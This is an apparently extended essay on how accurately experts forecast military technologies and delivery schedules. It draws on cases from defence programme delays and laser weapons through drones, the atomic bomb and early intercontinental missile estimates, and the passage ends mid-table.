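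Jones, White and colleagues studied 120 programmes in *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (2023) to see whether schedules had become more reliable. They expressed each slip as a percentage of the actual duration. The last column converts the median to a ratio of actual to planned duration.

| Decade of Milestone B | Programmes | Median slip | Width of the middle half, in percentage points | Median ratio |
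|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 12 | 24% | 27 | 1.32 |
| 1980s | 21 | 20% | 36 | 1.25 |
| 1990s | 27 | 21% | 44 | 1.27 |
| 2000s | 35 | 21% | 31 | 1.27 |
| 2010s | 25 | 8% | 28 | 1.09 |

The differences between decades were not statistically significant (P = 0.21). The 2010s look better, but 23 of that decade's 25 programmes were still under way and may have slipped further since.

The conversion assumes that Jones and colleagues used their formula as printed. They also report a slip of about 240% for one programme, which is possible under that formula only if the planned delivery date fell before the programme's official start. If they instead divided by the planned duration, the ratios would be slightly lower, between 1.08 and 1.24.

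The programme with the 240% slip was the MRAP, a mine-resistant vehicle that the Pentagon rushed to troops in Iraq. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, treat the same vehicle as a model of speed. Both can be correct, because a short delay is a large percentage of a very short schedule. Including the MRAP doubles the average slip for completed programmes from the 2000s, from 17% to 34%.

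The later ratios are lower than Marshall and Meckling's 1.5, but this is weak evidence of better planning. Marshall and Meckling looked for early estimates, whereas a Milestone B schedule comes after years of preliminary work. Dwyer also included upgrades to existing systems and used estimates from the start of production when earlier ones were missing.

A large slip can reflect an ambitious schedule rather than slow work. A 2018 Department of Defense analysis found that the median time to initial capability had fallen from 7.6 to 6.8 years since the department's 2016 report. But slip against plan had increased, because managers had set more aggressive schedules.

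### The 2026 assessment

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 had either no date or a classified one, and GAO expects the average to rise once programmes with long delays set new dates. In 2025, GAO reported that the expected time had risen by 18 months in a year, to almost 12 years. Part of any such change comes from programmes joining or leaving the list.

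These figures measure how long programmes take, not how late they are. Army Times (2026) confused the two in a headline that described the programmes as 12 years behind schedule. GAO's averages are much longer than Dwyer's, partly because GAO counts from an earlier date for programmes that began with a fast-track prototype.

Official delivery dates can also understate how late a programme is. Of 32 programmes that GAO examined closely, two had delayed initial capability by more than a year since the last assessment. Eight others had delayed tests or production decisions that normally come before it. The Navy's Columbia-class submarine was officially six months late, but the programme estimated that the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. For the newest version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons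 development timelines* (2026) gives a delay of 55 months for follow-on ships, up from 41 a year earlier, so delivery was about as far away as it had been then.

The MQ-25, a drone that will refuel Navy fighters from aircraft carriers, is expected to reach initial capability two and a half years late, according to Army Times.

| Event | Date | Years after the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Navy awards the development contract to Boeing | August 2018 | 0 |
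| Prototype refuels a fighter in flight | June 2021 | 2.8 |
| Initial capability, as first planned | 2024 | About 6 |
| Initial capability, allowing for the delay | About early 2027 | About 8.5 |

The drone took about 8.5 years against a scheduled 6, a ratio of about 1.4, so the schedule falls outside a 30% window. If experimental use counted as arrival, as it did for Kott and Perconti, the drone would have arrived three years early.

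The measured delay also depends on the starting date. Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, and Sherman, her speechwriter, recount that the MQ-25 grew out of an earlier plan for a carrier-based surveillance and strike drone. The Navy lowered its requirements, and the Pentagon later redirected the project to build a tanker. Measuring from the 2018 contract leaves out the years spent on the earlier design.

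### Why the dates slip

Uncertainty alone cannot explain why programmes are so consistently late. If each of Marshall and Meckling's ten systems had been as likely to arrive early as late, the chance of all ten being late would have been about one in a thousand. Marshall and Meckling blamed incentives. Contractors want the military to accept their proposals, the military wants support from the Pentagon and Congress, and the penalties for promising too much are small. In June 2026, GAO made the related point that the budget process requires programmes to secure long-term funding before the Pentagon knows what the military needs.

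Dwyer found some support for this explanation. Programmes begun when the defence secretary's office had weaker central control slipped by about 15% more than those begun under strong control, after allowing for several other differences. Officials outside the services have less reason to accept an optimistic date. The periods also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that oversight caused the shorter delays.

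Over-optimistic schedules are harder to identify in advance. Dwyer used a measure devised by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which compares a programme's planned duration with the average for similar systems. Dwyer reported that a programme whose plan is 10% shorter than average can expect to overrun by about 26%, but the equation behind that figure also predicts an overrun of about 25% for a plan of average length. The equation explains just 3% of the variation in overruns.

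Programmes that start with immature technology have more left to invent during their scheduled time. GAO considers most technology ready for product development at readiness level 7, the near-final prototype stage. The F-15EX fighter began on a fast-track pathway with technology at level 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. But it was a new version of an aircraft in service since the 1970s, so its success may owe as much to modest ambition as to careful testing of its parts. The Army, by contrast, did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after designating the programme for fast-track development, and then judged several of them immature.

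Managers seldom accept a less capable weapon to meet a deadline. Marshall and Meckling observed that contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance requirements than for missing dates, so a technical problem usually led to delay or extra cost. The requirements can also change. For example, a new estimate of enemy defences might require an aircraft to carry more equipment, and the extra weight then affects the rest of the design. But GAO criticises fixing requirements years ahead, because the finished system may be obsolete. It recommends delivering a basic version first and leaving immature features for later.

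Integration adds delay because components that work separately may not work together. Engineers often discover such problems in tests near the end of the schedule, when little time remains to fix them. The Air Force's project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber carries this risk. GAO (2026) reported that the Air Force plans to begin production with little or no developmental flight testing.

There is less evidence that funding cuts are a main cause. Marshall and Meckling found that none of their ten systems had received less development money than originally planned. Dwyer found no significant difference in slip between programmes begun while the overall defence budget was rising and those begun while it was falling. But the overall budget is a crude measure, because an individual programme can lose funding even when the overall budget is rising.

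### Programmes that never arrive

Cancelled programmes, like unfulfilled forecasts, are missing from the averages. Dwyer left them out and acknowledged that this might make the results too favourable. Jones and colleagues excluded 26 terminated programmes before selecting their sample. If all 26 had otherwise qualified, they would have made up 18% of an enlarged sample of 146. Counting them as later than the 120 programmes with dates would raise the median only moderately, because the middle programme would be about the 73rd of the 120 instead of the 60th. But a planner who relied on the published median would overlook the 18% chance of receiving nothing.

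The 2026 assessment includes several such cases. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years, and in March 2026 even those two were under review. OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, had cost more than $7 billion over more than 13 years when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. Future Combat Systems is a similar case.

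A programme can also start again under a new plan. According to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), the Army tried three times in eight years to produce an augmented-reality headset without delivering an operational capability. Measuring only the latest attempt against its own schedule would hide most of the delay.

Cancellation is sometimes the right decision, for example when a programme is no longer needed. But a forecaster who uses the average slip also needs to estimate the chance that a programme will be cancelled.

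### Did fast-track programmes do better?

Congress's defence act for 2016 created the "middle tier" pathway for programmes that could produce a prototype or field a system within five years. Dwyer doubted that it would suit many major programmes, because most types of system had taken longer than five years. A new deadline would not help unless the Pentagon also asked for simpler weapons.

GAO's results mostly support Dwyer. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 large programmes entered the pathway with immature technology. Of the four that entered with the aim of rapid fielding, only one had fully moved into production. The new B-52 engines also started on this pathway, and the Air Force now expects initial capability 14 years after the start. The five-year limit applied to the prototype phase, so this is not a nine-year slip, but the pathway did not make delivery fast. The Air Force has pushed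 back initial capability by more than 15 months since 2023 alone.

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. The aim was to field thousands of autonomous systems, mostly drones cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. The later deadline was August 2025, which the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also gives as the target.

Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks's team chose a two-year target because that was about as long as they could work before a new initiative had passed through the normal budget cycle. The team checked whether existing and proposed budgets already contained enough suitable systems, and judged that the technology could be ready. They also wanted the announcement to deter China and make Pentagon staff move faster. Hicks announced the goal before she had chosen any systems, so the date was partly meant to apply pressure.

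The programme started quickly. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and troops received the first deliveries in May 2024, about nine months after the announcement. The Pentagon saved time by buying systems already in development or production and by running several approval steps at once.

However, the quantity delivered fell short of the target. DefenseScoop (2025) reported soon after the deadline that current and former officials put deliveries in the hundreds. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Congressional Research Service also counted hundreds by August 2025. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon had delivered less than half the minimum.

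T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator, still considered it a success. Aviation Today (2025) quotes him as saying that his office had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more under contract before he left. But the original goal was to field the systems, and the drones under contract were still to be delivered. Other supporters argued that Replicator had changed how the Pentagon buys new technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). That may prove to be its most valuable result, but the delivery forecast was still wrong.

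Hicks and Sherman point to budget delays. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. These delays were a real obstacle, but they were foreseeable. By Hicks and Sherman's own count, the Pentagon had spent almost five years in total under stopgap budgets since 2011, so a realistic schedule in 2023 would have allowed for another stopgap.

Replicator continued after the deadline. In December 2025 the US commander in the Indo-Pacific said it was still active, and in June 2026 Hicks and Sherman wrote that its approach and funding appeared to have survived the change of administration. The Pentagon keeps the exact number of deliveries secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the final delay. To count as a hit under a 30% window, Replicator had to reach its goal by about the start of April 2026.

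## Why were sensors and computers easier to forecast than lasers and vehicles?

The cost of computing fell steadily for decades, so forecasters could judge roughly what would become affordable. Lasers and vehicles had no comparable trend. Their designers had to manage heat and weight, make many parts work together, and offer something armies would buy in place of an existing weapon. But the usual way of scoring forecasts exaggerates the gap in accuracy, because it doesn't show how often people underestimated computers.

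### The 1967 list

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge how many had happened. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list himself and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

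Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communications came true, but no other field did better than about half. Defence was one of those other fields, according to an earlier summary of the study. Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.87 against 0.65, for the forecasts of the 1990s.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident outside computing. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, for a separate list of "less likely" innovations, which implies that they thought the main 100 were even more likely. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. But for computers and communications, the success rate of 80% was only a little below what they expected.

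Three of the panel's four best-rated forecasts concerned computers or communications. The fourth was that lasers would have many uses, including measurement, communication, cutting, welding and destruction. By 2000 lasers were common in most of these roles, but no armed force was using one to shoot things down. The forecast of cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence was among the four worst-rated. So lasers were not especially hard to forecast, except as weapons for destroying distant targets.

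### Trends that lasted

Albright's explanation was that computers and communications were already improving steadily and falling in cost in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their work sustained the improvement.

Kott adds that a trend can continue when one technology replaces another. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy rose fairly smoothly from about 1900, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off as a new one replaced it. A forecaster could therefore expect cheaper computing without knowing what the next computer would be made of. Anyone forecasting laser weapons had to guess which kind of laser would work, and the STAR 21 committees guessed wrong when they backed free-electron lasers.

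However, other technologies had also been improving quickly in the 1960s. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, pointed out that someone who extended the trends in transport, materials and medicines in 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened, and he thought the Hudson Institute had made this mistake. Aircraft had gone from walking pace to three times the speed of sound in about 60 years, which may be why the US Air Force expected crewed aircraft to fly at four to eight times the speed of sound. A forecaster therefore also needs a reason to think a trend will continue. Chip designers could keep shrinking transistors for decades, but designers of fast aircraft were already struggling with heat from air friction.

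Kay named electronics as the one large area where the same method would have underestimated progress. This seems to conflict with Albright's finding that trends made computing predictable, but the scoring can explain the difference. Albright's panel asked only whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, not how early it arrived. If forecasters expect a new computer and a new laser in 20 years, and the computer arrives after 12 years and the laser after 28, both forecasts miss by eight years. This scoring would still count the computer forecast as right and the laser forecast as wrong.

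Kott and Perconti also used by-date scoring, so their result and Albright's show that forecasts of information technology were less likely to be too optimistic, but not that the dates were more accurate. The STAR 21 committees missed the web and the spread of personal computers, which is a reason for caution.

### Sixty years of laser forecasts

Hopes for laser weapons began soon after the first laser worked in 1960. A history from Optica, the optics society, describes Project Blackeye, a five-year, $27 million Air Force plan for lasers that could attack satellites. But the glass and ruby rods that produced the beams shattered from heat, and the Pentagon's research agency scaled down its work on such lasers around 1965. Gas lasers then revived interest in laser weapons, because flowing gas can carry heat away.

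The Defense Science Board (2007) described two later forecasts that failed, one from the early 1970s and one of its own from 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense at the Speed of Light* (1997) gave the schedule for the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 that would shoot down ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers for Surface, Air, and Missile Defense* (2015) later made more modest forecasts, as did Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, in the Washington Examiner's *New threats have Pentagon laser-focused*.

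| Date of forecast | What the forecaster expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Lasers could soon replace a short-range missile on fighters | No fighter carries one in service |
| 1997 | Three Airborne Laser aircraft in 2006 and seven in 2008 | The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2011 |
| 2001 | Several laser programmes would field weapons within 5 to 20 years | The US Army ordered its first production lasers in 2026 |
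| 2015 | Lasers with a range of about a mile could be ready for Navy ships in a few years | The Navy has put lasers on a few ships |
| 2019 | Useful laser weapons were "no more than a few years" away | Israel shot down about 40 drones with lasers in 2024 |

The forecast from the 1970s helped persuade the Air Force to cancel the missile that lasers were supposed to replace. When the Defense Science Board reviewed nine of the laser projects and uses behind its 2001 forecast, none had produced a fielded weapon. Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon acquisition official, joked that directed energy was "always five years away, no matter how many years go by", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Years is a Very Long Time*. He recalled hearing in the 1980s that it was only a few years off.

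The later forecasts did better, partly because they predicted less. Griffin's was roughly right if we count Israel's lasers and read "a few years" as about five. The 2001 forecast also does better under Kott and Perconti's lenient test, since the US Navy installed a prototype on the USS Ponce in August 2014, well within 20 years.

### Physics, integration and demand

The Airborne Laser shows why a project can look nearly finished when it isn't. In 1997 its director, Colonel Michael Booen, said that the technologies it needed had already been invented. The laser had reached 120% of the required power in tests, a mirror that corrected for turbulent air already existed, and the aircraft was an ordinary cargo plane. The programme was within 1% of its planned cost. The hardest remaining task was to cut the weight of each laser module from about 2,500 kg to 1,400 kg. Booen also said that the schedule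 ran for five years partly because people in Washington seldom looked further ahead.

The first aircraft was supposed to be ready for limited missions in late 2002, but the laser did not destroy a missile in a test until 2010. Even then it could not do its intended job. According to Time, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the laser would need 20 to 30 times more power to hit a missile from a useful distance. With the existing laser, the aircraft would have had to fly inside Iran to shoot down an Iranian missile soon after launch. Gates estimated that a working force would need 10 to 20 aircraft at $1.5 billion each.

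Laser weapons need so much power because a laser beam spreads as it travels. With the same mirror, doubling the range takes about four times the power, even in clear air, so 20 to 30 times the power would increase the range only about fivefold. A computer can become more useful as its parts get smaller and use less energy, but a laser weapon must still deliver enough energy to damage its target.

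Physical limits can make forecasting easier. They helped O'Hanlon reject the idea that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. Forecasters went wrong when they knew that a laser could work in principle but underestimated the power, cooling and fuel a useful weapon would need.

Integrating lasers into military systems caused further problems. By 2007 chemical lasers could produce about a megawatt, but the Defense Science Board found them suitable only for fixed sites and very large vehicles such as a 747. Solid-state lasers, which run on electricity, were smaller, but the board expected their near-term power to be almost a hundred times lower. The Army's Tactical High Energy Laser was otherwise successful, but the Pentagon ended it, partly because it was too complicated to supply and maintain on a battlefield.

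The board also blamed a lack of demand. Armed forces often already had a conventional weapon for the job, and the poor record of lasers gave commanders little reason to switch. Low demand explains the neglect of small lasers better than it explains the failure of the Airborne Laser, which took more than half of the Pentagon's spending on directed energy. Booen claimed that regional commanders wanted more of the aircraft than the Air Force planned to buy, but the laser's beam was too weak.

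### Are laser weapons in service now?

The US military is now buying a few laser weapons, but mostly for a different purpose from the one forecasters had in mind. In September 2026 the Army gave the manufacturer AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract for lasers to shoot down drones. The company described it as the first production contract for directed-energy weapons in American history (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). The Army will receive 26 lasers of 30 kilowatts each over five years (Keller, 2026, *US Military Awards First-Ever Laser Weapon Production Contract*).

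These lasers have a range of several kilometres and at most about a thirtieth of the Airborne Laser's power. Solid-state lasers have improved since 2007, but cheap drones also gave armies a reason to buy weak lasers. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used up many Patriot and THAAD interceptors against drones that Iran makes for tens of thousands of dollars each. AeroVironment says a laser shot costs less than $5, excluding the weapon itself. The contract works out at about $18 million per laser, although it may cover other things too. In 2007, well before the demand became urgent, the Defense Science Board had listed ground-based defence against drones among the promising uses of lasers.

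Israel's Iron Beam laser shows how hard it still is to say when a weapon is operational. The defence ministry announced in September 2025 that it was, and the armed forces received it that December. But The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reports that in March 2026 they acknowledged they were not using it regularly in the war with Iran. The air force later said it would need 14 batteries to make enough of a difference. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reported that the system was still not operational in August.

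Israeli lasers could be said to have arrived in 2024, when versions of the system shot down drones, in 2025, when Israel's defense ministry declared it ready, or in some later year. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's sources expected wider use by the end of the year. Some thought lasers able to stop long-range ballistic missiles were another five to ten years away, or more. The US Air Force had once planned to have such a weapon in 2006.

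Other militaries are also moving toward laser weapons. *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, relays a report that a Ukrainian laser shot down a jet-powered Russian drone for the first time. The US Army has committed to a joint laser programme by 2028 (Lawrence 2026, *After Army commits to Joint Laser Weapon System program by 2028*). Fitting the weapon into an existing force is now a bigger obstacle than the beam. The Army wants lasers that it can put on many kinds of vehicle (Trevithick, October 2026, *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons*). Keller (2026) reports in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet* that the Navy's goal of a laser on every ship may take longer than expected.

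### Guns, missiles and ground robots

Electromagnetic guns have a similar history to lasers, but without the late success. Peters and the STAR 21 committees were both too optimistic about them. The guns need very large pulses of electricity, and the current and friction wear out the barrel. The US Navy gave up on them in 2021, but Japan continued and test-fired one from a ship in 2023 and again in 2025. No country is known to have one in regular service. Unlike with lasers, no one has found a job that a much weaker version could do well enough.

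Hypersonic missiles have a more mixed record. Ballistic missiles have flown at more than five times the speed of sound since the 1950s, so the new challenge was manoeuvring at that speed inside the atmosphere, where the heat is intense. The United States lost two test gliders, in 2010 and 2011, each about nine minutes into its flight. The US Army planned to field its first hypersonic battery by September 2023 and missed the date by more than two years. Russia announced in December 2019 that its Avangard glider was in service, a year after O'Hanlon had listed hypersonic missiles among the technologies that might advance very fast. Both countries faced the same physics, but Russia had a stronger reason to hurry because it wanted to get past American missile defences.

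Unmanned ground vehicles are the clearest case of a target that looked reasonable but was far too early. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The goal implied that the technology could be ready by then, though it wasn't a neutral forecast. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best one covered only about seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, but the Army came nowhere near a third by 2015 and still has no large fleet of unmanned combat vehicles.

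Judges in Kott and Perconti's study gave high marks to a forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned by 2020. Six of the eight gave it full credit, one gave 0.7 and one gave nothing. The judges required only that working examples exist somewhere, while Congress had wanted a large part of the fleet to be unmanned. The gap between a working vehicle and a useful fleet was much larger than it would have been for software, which users can copy at almost no cost.

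### Why drones spread first

Small aerial drones are the main case in which a physical weapon mattered more than most forecasters expected. Forecasters did foresee the device. Newman's 1996 article predicted that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to send back pictures from several hundred yards ahead, and others expected swarms of armed drones. But few people foresaw that an army would use millions of cheap drones and lose most of them.

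A small drone depends on cameras, chips, batteries, radios and satellite navigation, all of which manufacturers had made cheap for phones and other consumer goods. The trends that helped people forecast computers were therefore also making this weapon cheaper. O'Hanlon missed much of this because he studied each technology separately.

Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 created the demand for armed drones. Ukraine was short of artillery shells, and a drone carrying a small explosive could replace them for some tasks. Such a drone was also simple to integrate, since it carried its own camera and weapon and needed little more than an operator and a radio link. The US military did not face the same pressure, and its Replicator programme fell well short of its target.

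Demand and cheap electronics cannot fully explain the spread of aerial drones in the Ukraine war, because ground robots had both, yet spread later and in much smaller numbers. Ukraine now uses thousands of ground robots, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but their physical task is harder. They have to cope with mud, craters and debris, and they easily lose their radio link behind hills and buildings, while an aerial drone can fly over most obstacles.

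This comparison suggests that demand can greatly speed up a technology whose parts already work, but does much less for one that still faces a physical obstacle. The Airborne Laser failed despite money and support, whereas the need to stop drones helped bring small lasers into production once they were powerful enough. Forecasters can use a long trend in cost and performance to predict with fair confidence that cheap parts will exist. It is harder to predict when armies will buy the finished weapon, since that may depend on a war.

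### Does any physical weapon follow a steady trend?

Infantry weapons may, but only by a measure that researchers chose because it rises smoothly. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 weapons, from medieval longbows to modern assault rifles. The energy of the arrow or bullet followed no regular trend over the centuries. So they combined four characteristics into one score:

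score = 0.0000011 × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

Here V is the projectile's speed in metres per second, D the effective range in metres, M the projectile's mass in kilograms and R the number of shots per minute. Kott and colleagues chose the exponents that made the score fit a smooth curve through time. They tried five kinds of curve and rejected the simplest, constant exponential growth, because it implied that rate of fire hardly mattered. In the version they preferred, growth itself speeds up:

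log₁₀(score) = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

The curve gives a logarithm of the score of 6.97 for 2050. The best weapon in their data reached 6.18, so the score would have to rise about sixfold. To see whether this was plausible, they added up the improvements engineers were already working on.

| Possible improvement by 2050 | Increase in the logarithm |
|---|---|
| Bullets 10% faster | 0.08 |
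| Effective range 70% longer, through computerised aiming | 0.54 |
| Bullets 80% heavier | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.78 |

The total is close to the 0.8 that the curve requires. The US Army began issuing a rifle with a heavier bullet and a computerised sight in 2024, so some of these improvements are already under way.

But infantry weapons may already be improving more slowly than the curve predicts, as happened with aircraft speeds after the 1960s. The curve passed 6.18, the best score in the data, in about 1991, so every later weapon recorded there scored below it. By 2019 the curve had reached about 6.55, so nearly half of the rise forecast for 2050 would only bring weapons up to the curve's 2019 level.

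Kott and colleagues also tested the method on the past by predicting later weapons from only the data available in 1800 or 1900. The average error for the curve they preferred was 11%. This appears to be an error in the logarithm of a weapon's score, since individual weapons often lie much further than 11% from the curve. For a modern rifle with a logarithm of about 6, an 11% error means a score almost five times too high or too low, which is nearly as large as the whole rise they forecast for 2050. They also chose the shape of the curve with the benefit of hindsight.

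The trend can give planners a rough range for the future performance of a familiar kind of weapon, but it cannot predict when a new kind, such as a laser rifle, will work. Kott and colleagues also warn that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better weapon. More than two-thirds of the improvement they identified would come from computerised aiming, so even their forecast for rifles depends mainly on progress in sensors and computers.

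## Did experts see the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile coming?

Some experts did, but hardly anyone could reliably date either weapon until a discovery had removed the main objection to it. In 1939, physicists' arguments seemed to rule out an atomic bomb, but the United States exploded one six years later. In the late 1940s, estimates of how long an intercontinental missile would take ranged from five years to more than 25, and the first ones entered service in 1959. After the discoveries, committees that had studied the engineering predicted the arrival of both weapons to within about three years.

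### Rutherford, Szilard and the doubts of 1939

In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine", as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported. He was right about the experiments he was describing, which split atoms by firing protons at them. So few protons hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* points out that he understood better than anyone how much energy the nucleus held. But his remark was wrong as a forecast about atomic power in general. Less than ten years later, in December 1942, a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

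Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and disagreed. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know which element would work and spent years on the wrong ones. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty, which held the patent, that it was no longer worth keeping. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and Szilard withdrew his letter when he heard. He was right about the principle, but he could not have given a useful date either.

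The discovery made a bomb conceivable, but ordinary uranium was a poor material for one. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which mostly slows or absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only the remaining 0.7%, uranium-235, splits readily, and the two are very difficult to separate because they are chemically almost identical. Slowed neutrons could still keep a reaction going, but too gradually for a bomb. The uranium would heat up and blow apart before releasing much of its energy.

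Two letters from August 1939 show how much opinions differed. Winston Churchill, relying on the physicist Frederick Lindemann, assured Britain's air minister that the discovery of nuclear fission would have no large-scale results for several years. Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were possible, though perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Churchill's timing was reasonable, since the bomb was six years away. Einstein's letter was right that such bombs were possible but too pessimistic about their weight.

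### The calculation that changed the forecast

Neutrons escape through the surface of a piece of uranium, but fission produces new ones throughout its volume. A larger piece has less surface relative to its volume, so above a certain size, the critical mass, it produces neutrons faster than it loses them. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass in 1939. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he didn't put numbers into it because physicists had only rough measurements of how neutrons behaved in uranium. Around February 1940, Otto Frisch, another refugee, asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235.

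Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that earlier arguments that seemed to rule out an atomic bomb had overlooked pure uranium-235. Fast neutrons could split it without slowing down first, so the reaction would finish before the metal had time to fly apart. They estimated a critical mass of about one pound, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. They expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite.

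A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, more than a hundred times what Frisch and Peierls estimated. They had assumed that neutrons split nuclei much more readily than they do, so they underestimated how far a neutron travels before it causes a fission, and therefore the critical radius. Because the mass depends on the cube of the radius, underestimating the radius by a factor of less than five made their estimate of the mass about a hundred times too small.

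Yet *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound. Both one pound and 50 kg are small enough for an aircraft to carry, so even the correct figure would have made the bomb look practical. The forecast changed without a new experiment. Peierls already had the formula but had lacked the right question and some rough numbers.

### The MAUD Committee's date

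Britain set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940 to investigate whether an atomic bomb was practicable. In its July 1941 report, the committee wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). For the date, it relied on Imperial Chemical Industries, which thought that enough uranium-235 for one bomb could be available by the end of 1943. The company would have known how to build the separation plant. The table compares the report's main estimates with the results.

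| | Estimate in 1941 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First uranium bomb | End of 1943 | About the end of July 1945 |
| Uranium in each bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 | About 64 kg of enriched uranium |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons |
| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | About $500 million for the American diffusion plant |

The uranium bomb took about four years instead of the estimated two and a half, a ratio of 1.6. The first test, on 16 July 1945, used plutonium, but it came only two weeks earlier. Even with a 30% margin, the estimate was almost a year too short. The ratio is very close to the average of 1.5 that Marshall and Meckling found for aircraft and missiles in the 1950s, so once the physics was clear, the bomb's schedule slipped about as much as an ordinary weapon's.

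But the committee had assumed that no major unforeseen difficulty would arise, and it had warned that any considerable delay in starting would push back the date equally. The US Army did not take charge of the work until the summer of 1942. Measured from then, the bomb took about three years, which is only 1.2 times the estimate and inside the window. The late start does not explain the error in the cost estimate. The plant cost about 25 times as much as the committee expected, and the United States also paid for other ways of making bomb material in case the plant's method failed.

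The error in critical mass mattered less than it might have. The committee wanted a plant that would make about 1 kg of uranium-235 a day, enough for almost three bombs a month at 11 kg each. If each bomb had needed 50 kg, the plant would still have made enough for one every seven weeks.

Forecasts became much more accurate near the end of the project. In its final year, its director, Groves, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that he expected the first uranium bomb by about 1 August 1945 and a test of a second, harder design in early July. Both dates were right to within about two weeks. He also admitted that scientific difficulties had ended earlier hopes of having the second design in late spring.

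### Vannevar Bush and the long-range rocket

Germany's V-2 rocket could carry about a ton of explosive 200 miles, and no defence could stop it in flight. In August 1945 von Kármán's scientific group told the US Army Air Forces that a rocket able to cross an ocean could be built. Four months later Vannevar Bush, who had directed America's wartime weapons research, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was impossible and would remain so for many years. According to Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* (1964), he doubted that anyone knew how to make one that would carry an atomic bomb and land on a chosen city, and he wished the public would stop thinking about such a weapon.

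Bush's objection was mainly about accuracy and cost. Half of the V-2s aimed at a target 200 miles away missed by more than ten miles, or 5% of the range. The same percentage error over 5,000 miles would be 250 miles. In a 1949 book Bush added that the V-2 was already near the limit for a single-stage rocket, and that long-range missiles would "never stand the test of cost analysis". He argued that nobody would trust a scarce and expensive atomic bomb to a missile that might miss.

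*The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) traces what other experts told the Air Force. The next table compares the clearest dated estimates for an intercontinental rocket or a similar supersonic missile with the first deployments in 1959.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1947 | General Ira Eaker | 5 years, with an effort like the atomic bomb's | Untested |
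| Spring 1947 | Military scientists in Washington | At least 25 years | At least 13 years too late |
| October 1947 | Aircraft companies | 10–15 years | Range includes 1959 |
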